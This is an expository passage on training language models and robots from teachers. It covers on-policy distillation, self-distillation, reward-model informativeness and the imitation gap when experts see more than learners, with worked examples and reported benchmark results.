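Some learners don't need demonstrations. AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random moves, used no human games, and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero had successes to learn from right away. A model that writes random words will almost never produce a proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), supervised examples maintain behaviour that the learner wouldn't yet discover alone, and practice deals with failures that appear only once it acts for itself.

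### The most accurate judge may not be the best teacher

Engineers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a learner very slowly. If it gives nearly the same score to everything a particular learner writes, the scores give that learner little information about which answers are better. A less accurate model that spreads its scores more widely can produce a better learner in the same training time.

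Suppose that a learner gives three kinds of answer, bad, good and best, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. (The numbers are invented.) In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the pressure on answer $k$ is

$$\pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the answer's probability, $r_k$ its score and $\bar r$ the learner's average score. An accurate reward model that scores the answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 pushes the bad answer down with a force of 0.0036. A model that wrongly swaps the top two, and scores the answers 0, 1 and 0.9, pushes it down with a force of 0.228, about 63 times as strong. It will favour the merely good answer over the best one in the end, but it gets rid of the bad one much sooner.

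The accurate model might use the full range from 0 to 1 and still behave like this, if its scores differ widely only for expert answers that this learner never writes. It could be the better teacher for a stronger learner, because the value of its scores for training depends on the learner even though its accuracy does not. Some training methods rescale the scores within each group of attempts, which would remove the difference in this example, but rescaling tiny differences also magnifies any noise in them.

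### A score for every token

Even a well-spread reward gives only one number for a whole answer. A student that gets a long calculation wrong learns that the result was bad, but not which step caused the error. On-policy distillation scores every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares these training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Learning from demonstrations is like watching a grandmaster make strong moves in positions that a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a chess engine grade each of the novice's own moves.

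The company based its method on earlier work by Agarwal and others and by Gu and others, and it names DAgger as an inspiration. The training works like this:

1. The student writes an answer to a training question, and the computer stores the probability that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher model processes the finished answer once and computes the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
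3. The program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive difference more probable and tokens with a negative difference less probable, in proportion to the size of the difference.
5. The student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If $x$ is the question, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the prefix before it, the signal for that token is

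$$A_t = \log T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with $T$ for the teacher's probability and $S$ for the student's. Take the pupil who wrote 18 + 17 = 25, and suppose that a language model makes the same mistake in three tokens: the units digit, the ten to carry, and the tens digit. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
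|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (units digit) | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.18 |
| 0 (tens to carry) | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 2 (tens digit) | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the forgotten ten. The last token makes the answer wrong but gets almost no penalty, because 2 is the right digit if nothing was carried. Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalized the phrases that led the student to treat the question as pure arithmetic, rather than the wrong final answer.

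Averaged over everything the student might write, the signal is the negative of a KL divergence. Training therefore minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big]$$

Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's answers rather than the teacher's. It penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers minimises the forward version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, S)$, which penalises the student for failing to write things the teacher would.

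With the reverse version, a student gets no feedback on tokens it never produces, so it can only learn to choose better among those it already sometimes produces. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with supervised training on the teacher's answers, which makes it possible for the student to produce new tokens, and then switches to training on the student's own answers.

### Accuracy and cost

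In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a student model with eight billion parameters. Supervised training on 400,000 questions with model-written answers brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of hard problems from an American mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. By extrapolating the supervised results, the company estimated that the student would have needed about two million questions to reach 70% through supervised training alone. It estimates that distillation takes 9 times less computation if the written answers already exist, and 30 times less if a teacher has to produce them first.

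Those ratios depend on the extrapolated figure, since nobody ran the longer supervised training. The compute estimate also assumes a teacher with 32 billion parameters. According to a footnote, the teacher was actually Qwen3-8B, which did slightly better in that role, so the real compute was lower than the estimate. Qwen3-8B is the same size as the student and differs from it only in having had further training, so a teacher doesn't have to be a bigger model.

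The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, had already made a cleaner comparison. It applied reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation to the same eight-billion-parameter model, which had first been trained on other models' answers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

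Thinking Machines Lab trained one model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation, but the 70 steps were still needed to produce the teacher. According to the company, most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and distillation skips this search by teaching a strategy that another model has already found.

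A token-by-token signal also lets the student learn more from each question. In another experiment, the student practised on a single problem about a limit, making 256 attempts in each of 20 steps, and came close to its teacher's AIME score. With reinforcement learning, a model that practises repeatedly on one question often memorises the final answer.

### Restoring and merging skills

A teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, mixed with some general chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat questions. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%, although this stage didn't include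 any.

Several developers now use the method in this way. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained in successive reinforcement-learning stages with different goals, where each stage can erode what the model learned in earlier ones. In the last stage of training, the final version of the model from each earlier stage acts as the teacher for the kind of question it was trained on.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes a way to combine specialists. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers train separate teachers by reinforcement learning for areas such as mathematics, coding and web search. A single student then answers questions from all of these areas, and each answer gets its signal from the teacher for that area. By default, the student also receives ordinary rewards for correct results:

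$$A_t = \log \frac{T_{\text{area}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{reward}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the ordinary rewards. On the 2025 AIME problems, the student improved from 89.3% to 94.1%, just ahead of its teacher's 93.9%. It beat the best available teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks, usually by less than two points. The results don't support the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student gained only 2.9 of the 9.2 points it needed to match the best teacher, and its score for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

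The place of this stage in the training sequence varies. It comes last for GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Flash, but *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using it for smaller models, after they have copied their teachers' answers. In all four cases, the models learn by copying before they reach this stage.

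### Learning from a solution without copying it

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, and developers of the most capable models may not have one. But a model can do better on a particular question while it has the solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make one model act as both teacher and student.

In their example, the student has to find the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. It sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with a reference solution added to its input (the derivative is $6x + 2$, which is 14 at that point) and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. As before, the teacher writes nothing. It computes the probabilities it would give to the next token at every point in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.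 If $y^*$ is the reference solution, $\hat y$ the student's answer and $D$ a measure of the difference between two distributions, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim S}\Big[\sum_n D\big(T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n}) \,\big\|\, S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

The dot stands for all possible next tokens, so the program compares whole distributions, not just the probability of the token the student chose. The teacher's parameters stay fixed at their starting values, which Zhao and colleagues found made training more stable.

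The paper's table compares this method's average scores on four sets of competition problems with those of supervised fine-tuning on the solutions and of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | Self-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 4 billion | 48.3% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.8% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% |

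The differences in accuracy are small, and each figure is the best of up to 15 checkpoints, so the results don't clearly show which method is best. The reduction in generated text is more convincing. GRPO used eight attempts per question, each up to 16,384 tokens long, while self-teaching used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens. In a direct comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model, self-teaching reached similar scores with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens. It did worse than GRPO on the smallest model, probably because a weak model can't interpret a solution well enough to judge another attempt by it.

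Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, apply the same idea to expert demonstrations in general. If $c$ is the demonstration and $\pi$ the model, they show that the training amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

An answer $y$ earns a high reward if the model assigns it a much higher probability with the demonstration in its input than without it. The learner can therefore produce its own answers instead of reproducing the expert's words, and the demonstration is used to judge them. The method resembles inverse reinforcement learning in this respect, but it uses the model's ability to learn from an example in its input instead of searching for a reward function.

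This works only if the model is a good teacher once it has seen a demonstration. When choosing the right software tool for a request, a seven-billion-parameter model succeeded on 42% of examples without a demonstration and on 100% with one. Since the demonstration contained the correct choice for the same request, the model could have scored 100% by copying. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore read 50 of the model's explanations and found sound reasoning in all of them.

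The researchers then compared self-teaching with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. To test how well the model learned new knowledge, they used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it had never seen. After supervised training on questions about the articles, the model answered 80% of new questions fully correctly, compared with 89% after self-teaching. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%. When one model learned three skills in a row, supervised fine-tuning on each new skill damaged the earlier ones, while self-teaching largely preserved them.

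Supervised fine-tuning and self-teaching differed most when the demonstrations left out the reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues took a model that reasons at length before answering and trained it on medical questions with short answers. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by nearly a third, because the model was imitating experts who didn't show their reasoning. Self-teaching raised its accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the responses' original length.

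When the student copied answers written by the same teacher, which had been given the demonstration, it did better than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than when the teacher judged the student's own answers. So part of the benefit comes from giving the demonstration to the teacher instead of having the student copy it, and part comes from training the student on its own attempts.

Self-teaching takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning because the student has to write answers during training. Its results also depend heavily on the model. On science questions, it scored below supervised fine-tuning on a model with three billion parameters, but four points above it on one with seven billion and seven points above it on one with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to use self-teaching to turn a model that doesn't reason step by step into one that does,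 so supervised fine-tuning remains the better choice for a large change in behaviour.

The student can also pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. Some students began their answers with "Based on the text..." although they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this. *iSDFT* (2026) describes a more general underlying problem, which is that the method treats the probabilities of the teacher, which sees the demonstration, as the complete answer at each token rather than just a hint about which direction to move. The paper proposes an adjustable target instead.

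### One token is a noisy sample

Zhao and colleagues compare whole distributions, but most versions of on-policy distillation look only at the token that the student happened to choose, because this is much cheaper. The example of 18 + 17 shows what gets lost. Suppose that the student can write only 0 or 1 for the ten to carry, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the teacher gives them 0.03 and 0.97. The full reverse KL divergence at that point is

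$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.03} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.97} \approx 1.44$$

A program that samples one token gets 3.00 if the student writes 0, and −0.89 if it writes 1. The average is right, but no single sample is close to it. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) notes that this noise can make a student's answers less varied and lead the student to settle on a few habits too early.

Training usually also simplifies the signal by judging each token only by its own difference, although a bad token can lead to bad tokens later. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that this shortcut biases the signal, but that the upper limit on the noise then grows with the square of the answer's length instead of its fourth power. Doubling the length therefore raises the limit by a factor of 4 instead of 16. For this reason, they keep the shortcut and look for problems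 in the one-token comparison. They found three in experiments with mathematics questions.

Most tokens get a negative signal, so the few positive ones have a large influence, and some of these are filler words. The teacher also becomes unreliable on text that it would never have written. Because it scores one token at a time, it can give every token a good score even when the answer as a whole is worthless. In one example, the student got stuck repeating itself. After several repetitions another one is easy to predict, so the teacher gave the repeated words a high probability and the student got hardly any penalty.

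A remaining technical problem is that two models may divide the same text into different tokens. If the student writes a tag as three tokens and the teacher divides it differently, the teacher gives the student's first token a very low probability even though the text is identical.

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to compare the two models on the several tokens that the teacher considers most likely at each point. In one test on five sets of mathematics problems, the student averaged 28.2% before training and the teacher 56.0%. One-token distillation raised the student's average to 36.4%, and the new method raised it to 41.7%. But one-token distillation reached 40.7% when it ignored the tokens that the two models divide differently, so most of the improvement over one-token distillation in this test came from fixing that technical problem. The abstract's gain of 19.8% comes from another test,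 in which the student also learned household tasks in a text game. There the average rose from 34.8% with one-token distillation to 41.7% with the new method. When both methods ignored the problem tokens, it rose only from 36.6% to 38.6%.

Other comparisons also slightly favour a fuller signal. When Zhao and colleagues trained their four-billion-parameter model with whole distributions, it solved 84.1% of the 2025 AIME problems within eight tries, compared with 82.1% for the one-token version, but training took more memory. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 put considerable engineering effort into using whole distributions in a very large model. *MOPD* (2026), however, found that one-token and several-token signals did about equally well when the teachers and the student came from the same model. With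 a stronger teacher of different origin, the several-token version collapsed, so a fuller signal can't make up for a poorly matched teacher.

### Steps where the teacher doesn't help

All these methods assume that the student will do better if it becomes more like the teacher. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, tested this one reasoning step at a time. Their student had 1.7 billion parameters and their teacher four billion. They cut the student's solutions to mathematics problems into steps, and for each of 30,000 steps they let the student finish the problem 128 times from each of three starting points: just before the step, just after the student's own step, and just after a replacement written by the teacher. If $V$ is the share of attempts that end in the right answer, the value of each step is

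$$A_{\text{student}} = V_{\text{after student's step}} - V_{\text{before}}, \qquad A_{\text{teacher}} = V_{\text{after teacher's step}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

The student always has to finish the problem itself, so a brilliant step has no value if the student can't follow it up. The table gives the average values in percentage points and the share of steps that raised or lowered the student's chances.

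| Solution the step came from | Student's own step | Teacher's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3.2 (51.6% helped, 32.6% hurt) | +0.7 (44.8% helped, 41.2% hurt) |
| Incorrect | −2.1 (30.2% helped, 43.0% hurt) | +6.4 (49.8% helped, 26.0% hurt) |

The teacher's steps clearly helped on average in solutions that were going to fail, though a quarter of them did harm. They hurt almost as often as they helped in solutions that were going to succeed. This is partly expected, since a correct solution is likely to contain good steps. But plain on-policy distillation doesn't take into account whether a solution succeeded, so it keeps correcting a student that is doing well in its own way.

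The training signal barely correlated with the quality of the student's steps. He and Li averaged the difference between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities over each step and compared it with the value of the student's step. The correlation was −0.09 in correct solutions and +0.11 in incorrect ones. They also looked for a signal that would predict where replacing the student's step with the teacher's would help, but every correlation was below 0.08 in size. This is indirect evidence about distillation, because the experiment swapped whole steps, whereas training only slightly changes the probabilities of tokens the student has already written.

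Because no signal could pick out the right steps, He and Li judged each solution as a whole. Their method rewards the student's own reasoning when the answer is correct and applies the teacher's signal when it is wrong. It also gives more weight to questions that the student rarely solves. Across eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and logic, the student averaged 43.8% before training, 54.0% after plain on-policy distillation and 59.4% with the new method. The best of the other methods they tried reached 55.8%.

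He and Li trained plain distillation for 100 steps and the new method for up to 500, so the comparison is not quite even. They kept the training the same when they removed one part of their method at a time. The average fell to 55.2% without the rewards for correct solutions and to 50.0% without the teacher's signal on incorrect ones. The method also needs questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, which rules out most requests to a chatbot.

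## Experts who see or know what the learner does not

Corrections and practice can't give a robot a sense it lacks, so the coffee robot, which can't smell, will never learn to tell sour milk from fresh. Roboticists often use experts with privileged information, which the learner can't perceive, because their demonstrations are easy to produce. In a simulator, a program that reads the exact position of every wall and vehicle can generate as many demonstrations as needed for a learner that will have only a camera.

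### Copying an average

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) worked out what a copier learns from such an expert. Write $s$ for the full state and $o$ for the part of it that the learner observes. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, behaviour cloning leads to

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big]$$

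The copier learns the expert's average behaviour over all the states that look the same to it. If one carton in ten is sour and the robot can't tell which, it will throw away one carton in ten, chosen at random. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the copier's the imitation gap. More demonstrations give the robot a better estimate of the average, but they don't narrow the gap.

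Averaging an expert's good decisions can produce a bad one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent faces four doors. The first has a ten-digit lock and gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each, and the good one changes every time. The expert knows which door is good and always opens it. An agent that copies the expert without knowing this opens one of the three at random and gets $(2-2-2)/3$, or about −0.67 points on average. It would do better to learn the code and open the first door, but the expert never demonstrates that.

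### The lighthouse

Another example from the same paper shows why an agent that copies an expert doesn't learn to look for information it lacks. The agent starts at 0 on a line of cells that runs from −10 to 10. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent sees only one cell to each side. The expert knows where the goal is and walks there in 10 steps.

A sensible learner picks a direction and sticks to it. After 9 steps it can see the end of the line. Half the time the goal is there and one more step reaches it, for a total of 10. The rest of the time the learner has to walk 19 steps back to the other end, for a total of 28. The average is

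$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 28 = 19$$

The copier does something else. As long as neither end is in view, the expert goes left in half of the cases that look like this and right in the other half, so the copier steps left or right at random. Let $E(k)$ be the average number of steps it takes from cell $k$ until it first reaches 9 or −9. Each step takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells, so

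$$E(k) = 1 + \tfrac12 E(k-1) + \tfrac12 E(k+1), \qquad E(9) = E(-9) = 0$$

The solution is $E(k) = 81 - k^2$, which gives 81 steps from the start. The copier can then see one end, which reveals where the goal is. If it remembers this, it copies the expert correctly from then on and needs 1 or 19 more steps, an average of 10. The total is 91 steps, nearly five times as many as a sensible search takes. A copier that forgot what it had seen as soon as it turned back would need 244 steps.

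The result assumes that training covers every possible history evenly, including those that no expert would produce. A copier that remembered its own moves but trained only on the expert's walks would learn a different rule. The expert never turns around, so each step in the recordings perfectly predicts the next. This copier would choose its first step at random and keep going in the same direction. That is a good way to search, but if the copier reached the wrong end, it would face a situation that no recording contains.

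Weihs and colleagues also trained learners to copy an expert in a two-dimensional version, varying how far each could see. When both could see equally far, the learner's policy was close to the best possible with its range of vision. The learner did much worse if the expert could see even slightly farther.

### Driving with a narrower view

Human drivers and self-driving cars also perceive different things. A driver hears a horn that a car without microphones misses, while the car's sensors cover the driver's blind spots. To measure the effect of such differences, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (*IGDrivSim*, 2024) trained simulated cars on about 153,000 short recordings of human driving and restricted what the cars could see. Some cars learned by behaviour cloning alone. Others combined cloning with reinforcement learning, using a simple penalty for hitting another vehicle or leaving the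 road. The table gives the share of about 44,000 test scenes with each kind of failure.

| What the car could see | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalties | Off the road, cloning | Off the road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Within 6 metres | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Within 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A forward cone of 4 metres | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

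Cloned cars with a narrower view had more collisions, but a car that sees only four metres would probably crash more often however it learned to drive. Comparing cars with the same view gives stronger evidence of a gap, because the penalties led to a safer policy that cloning had failed to find. But the penalties also helped cars that could see everything in the recordings, so part of the improvement may come from practice alone. The penalties cut the share of scenes in which a car left the road by 40% with the four-metre circle and 14% with the full view, which fits the theory, though the reduction with the cone was only 16%.

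The cars that trained with penalties also braked hard when something came into view. Human drivers had seen such things earlier and slowed down smoothly, so their recordings contain few examples of the hard braking needed by a car that can't see as far.

The same paper includes a cleaner test in a maze, where researchers can estimate how well a learner with a limited view could do. A learner that saw only its surroundings did poorly after copying an expert that always saw the goal. It quickly reached the best possible score when it copied an expert that had the same limited view and so had to search for the goal.

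### Ignoring the expert where copying fails

If the learner can practise and a reward function is available, it can use the expert's advice selectively. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, gives the learner's network a second output that trains only by imitation. This output shows how well anyone with the learner's view could predict the expert. If $d(s)$ is the KL divergence between the expert's choice and the prediction in state $s$, the expert's advice gets the weight

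$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

and reinforcement learning gets the remaining $1 - w(s)$. In the middle of the lighthouse line, the expert is certain of the direction while the second output gives it a probability of one half, so $d = \ln 2$. With $\alpha = 4$, for example, the advice gets a weight of only 1/16, and the learner has to discover by trial how to search. Once it has seen an end, the prediction is correct, $d$ is zero and the advice gets its full weight.

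In the game with four doors, ADVISOR earned 1 point, the most a learner can expect without knowing which door is good. Imitation alone earned −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone earned nothing, because a learner is unlikely to guess the right code out of 59,049. More conventional ways of mixing imitation and reinforcement learning earned −0.17 at best.

On a standard test of navigating to a given point in realistic buildings, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning, 76.7% for imitation and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two. On a harder test, finding an object of a given type, ADVISOR had a higher success rate than reinforcement learning after a tenth of the training (22.7% to 11.1%) but a slightly lower one at the end (29.9% to 31.6%).

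### Putting a price on looking

Sometimes nobody can supply a reward function for the learner to practice with. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, try to infer one from the demonstrations, but the demonstrations can't contain all the information needed. In their main example, one of two doors hides gold worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points. An agent can listen for the tiger before it opens a door, which deducts 1 point. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. An agent that copies the expert therefore opens a door at random and loses 45 points on average, while an agent with perfect hearing could listen once and then collect the gold, for a total of 9 points.

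From the expert's choices, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can infer that gold is good and tigers are bad. It can't infer what listening costs, because the expert never had a reason to pay for it. Vuorio and colleagues therefore ask the designer to supply that part. Their method works in three stages:

1. The program infers a reward function from the demonstrations, taking into account that each expert knew something the learner will not.
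2. The designer lists the states in which the learner may explore and gives a range of plausible values for them. These values are multiples $k$ of the highest possible reward. With a top reward of 10, $k = -0.1$ makes each act of listening cost 1 point.
3. The learner trains in a simulator to earn as much of this combined reward as possible, while updating its beliefs about what it can't see.

Suppose the agent hears correctly 85% of the time. If it listened once and then opened the more promising door, it would score $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ points on average. It does better to listen again. If it hears the same thing twice, it has a 97% chance of being right, and opening the door is worth about 6.7 points on average.

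In the experiments, agents listened longer and found the gold more often as $k$ rose. But at $k = 1$, listening was worth as much as finding the gold, so they never opened a door. In a larger maze, a range of middle values worked about as well as a reward function the researchers wrote by hand. These were small test problems in which the agent could update its beliefs exactly and the designer already knew where exploring was safe, whereas the designer of a household robot would have to work out what is safe in every kitchen.

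### Experts that accept the learner's limits

The expert itself can also change. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the expert by reinforcement learning and subtract a penalty whenever it acts in a way that the learner wouldn't. If $\pi_T$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_S$ the learner's, the expert maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big) \big]$$

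The expert and the learner take turns training. Computing the learner's choice at every step would require rendering a camera image, which is slow, so a third network learns to predict that choice from the information available to the expert. The penalty discourages the expert from entering situations that the learner will misread, and another term in the training objective pulls the expert's choices towards the learner's.

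In a test maze, only the expert could tell a safe path from lava. An ordinary expert took the path, and the learners that copied it, including one trained with DAgger, failed to follow. Correcting a learner's mistakes doesn't help if the correct action depends on a difference the learner can't see. The expert with the penalty walked around the maze, and its learner reached the goal in every test.

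Messikommer and colleagues then trained a drone to avoid pillars and a robot arm to open a drawer, each using a camera. The experts knew the positions of the pillars and the drawer. The table shows how often the learners succeeded.

| Training method | Drone | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| New network design, ordinary expert | 38% | 61% |
| New network design, expert with penalty | 46% | 88% |

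The experts succeeded at least 98% of the time. Much of the improvement came from the network design, in which expert and learner share the layers that turn an internal description of the scene into an action. Changing the expert added 8 percentage points for the drone, which is within the variation between training runs, and 27 for the drawer. It also made the drone turn its camera to face the direction of flight, although its expert had no use for a camera, and made the arm stop blocking the view of the drawer's handle.

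An engineer can impose similar limits by hand. In *LEAD* (2025), Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues changed a standard expert for a driving simulator so that it ignored pedestrians and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. The expert also slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and braked for visible hazards nearby even when its exact measurements showed no collision was coming. Its own score stayed the same. With the same amount of data, the learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones.

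They also narrowed the gap by giving the learner more information. The expert had a detailed route, while the learner saw only the next waypoint and often steered straight for it through other traffic. After other changes to the learner's network, showing it the previous, current and next waypoints raised its score on short routes from 87.3 to 89.3.

The better teacher in these driving tests drove no worse than the other expert, but *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the better teacher performed worse. The learner searches a building for every object of a given type, such as chairs, within a limited number of steps. One expert knew where all the objects were and planned the quickest route between them. Another knew which types of room tend to contain which objects, but had to enter a room to see what was in it. This expert, the better teacher, found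 fewer objects within the limit, but it had to decide which rooms were worth searching.

Learners that copied the searching expert found 72.7% of the objects within 2,000 steps, compared with 65.5% for those that copied the all-knowing expert. Even a simple expert that kept heading for unexplored space trained a better learner (68.5%) than the all-knowing one. The searching expert produced the best learner at every time limit, though the tests covered only ten buildings.

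### When an average is good enough

A large gap between what the teacher and the learner can see doesn't always do much harm. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose which medical tests to order for a patient by copying a teacher. The teacher has access to the diagnosis and all test results, including those of tests not yet ordered, and ranks the tests by how much each would improve a diagnostic model's prediction. Meng and colleagues estimate that even an ideal learner without this extra information could match only 30% to 53% of the teacher's first choices, depending on the data set. The program still did as well as or better than specialised methods. For patients with brain tumours, it achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy at less than a quarter of the cost of ordering every test.

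The medical case probably differs from the lighthouse because every action of the medical teacher gathers information. A learner that averages those actions still orders tests, and a test that helps most similar patients is a reasonable guess for the next one. The lighthouse expert never gathers information, and averaging left and right doesn't help the learner find the goal. The medical teacher's extra knowledge also mattered little. When Meng and colleagues replaced this teacher with one that saw the test results but not the diagnosis, the learner's average accuracy for brain tumours fell only from 81.0% to 80.0%. With a teacher that chose at random, accuracy was 76.7%.

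### Facts that a language model doesn't know

People who write example answers for a chatbot can look things up and can't see which facts the chatbot has already learned. In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that training on these answers teaches models to make things up. A language model learns most of its facts in the first, much larger stage of training, and learns some of them better than others. Fine-tuning on a modest number of answers mainly teaches it how to use those facts in its replies.

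Suppose a training answer gives the birthplace of a minor poet. If the model has already learned the birthplace, the answer trains it to state what it has learned. If it hasn't, the answer trains it to guess. An answer of "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered trains it to hold back. The right training answer depends on what the model has already learned, so the writer can't choose it from knowledge of the subject alone.

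Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, because rewards can depend on whether the model's own answer is right. In a simple version, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ should then answer only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 4$, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. It can learn to apply this rule if it has some internal sense of its certainty, which Schulman thought likely.

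In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested part of the argument. They asked a model short factual questions many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of this damage, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Training only on the facts it knew best was not ideal either, and examples it sometimes got right were especially useful.

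This supports Schulman's warning about the data but doesn't fully test his explanation. The experiment measured wrong answers to short questions, and a model could give more of them because new facts interfere with old ones, without having learned any general habit of guessing.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines the habit more directly. When a question is far from what the model knows, its reply tends to be similar to the answers paired with unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. The model makes confident statements if those answers were confident, but when the researchers changed them to "I don't know", it gave that reply instead. This resembles the copier in the lighthouse, which falls back on an average when it can't see what the expert's choice depended on.

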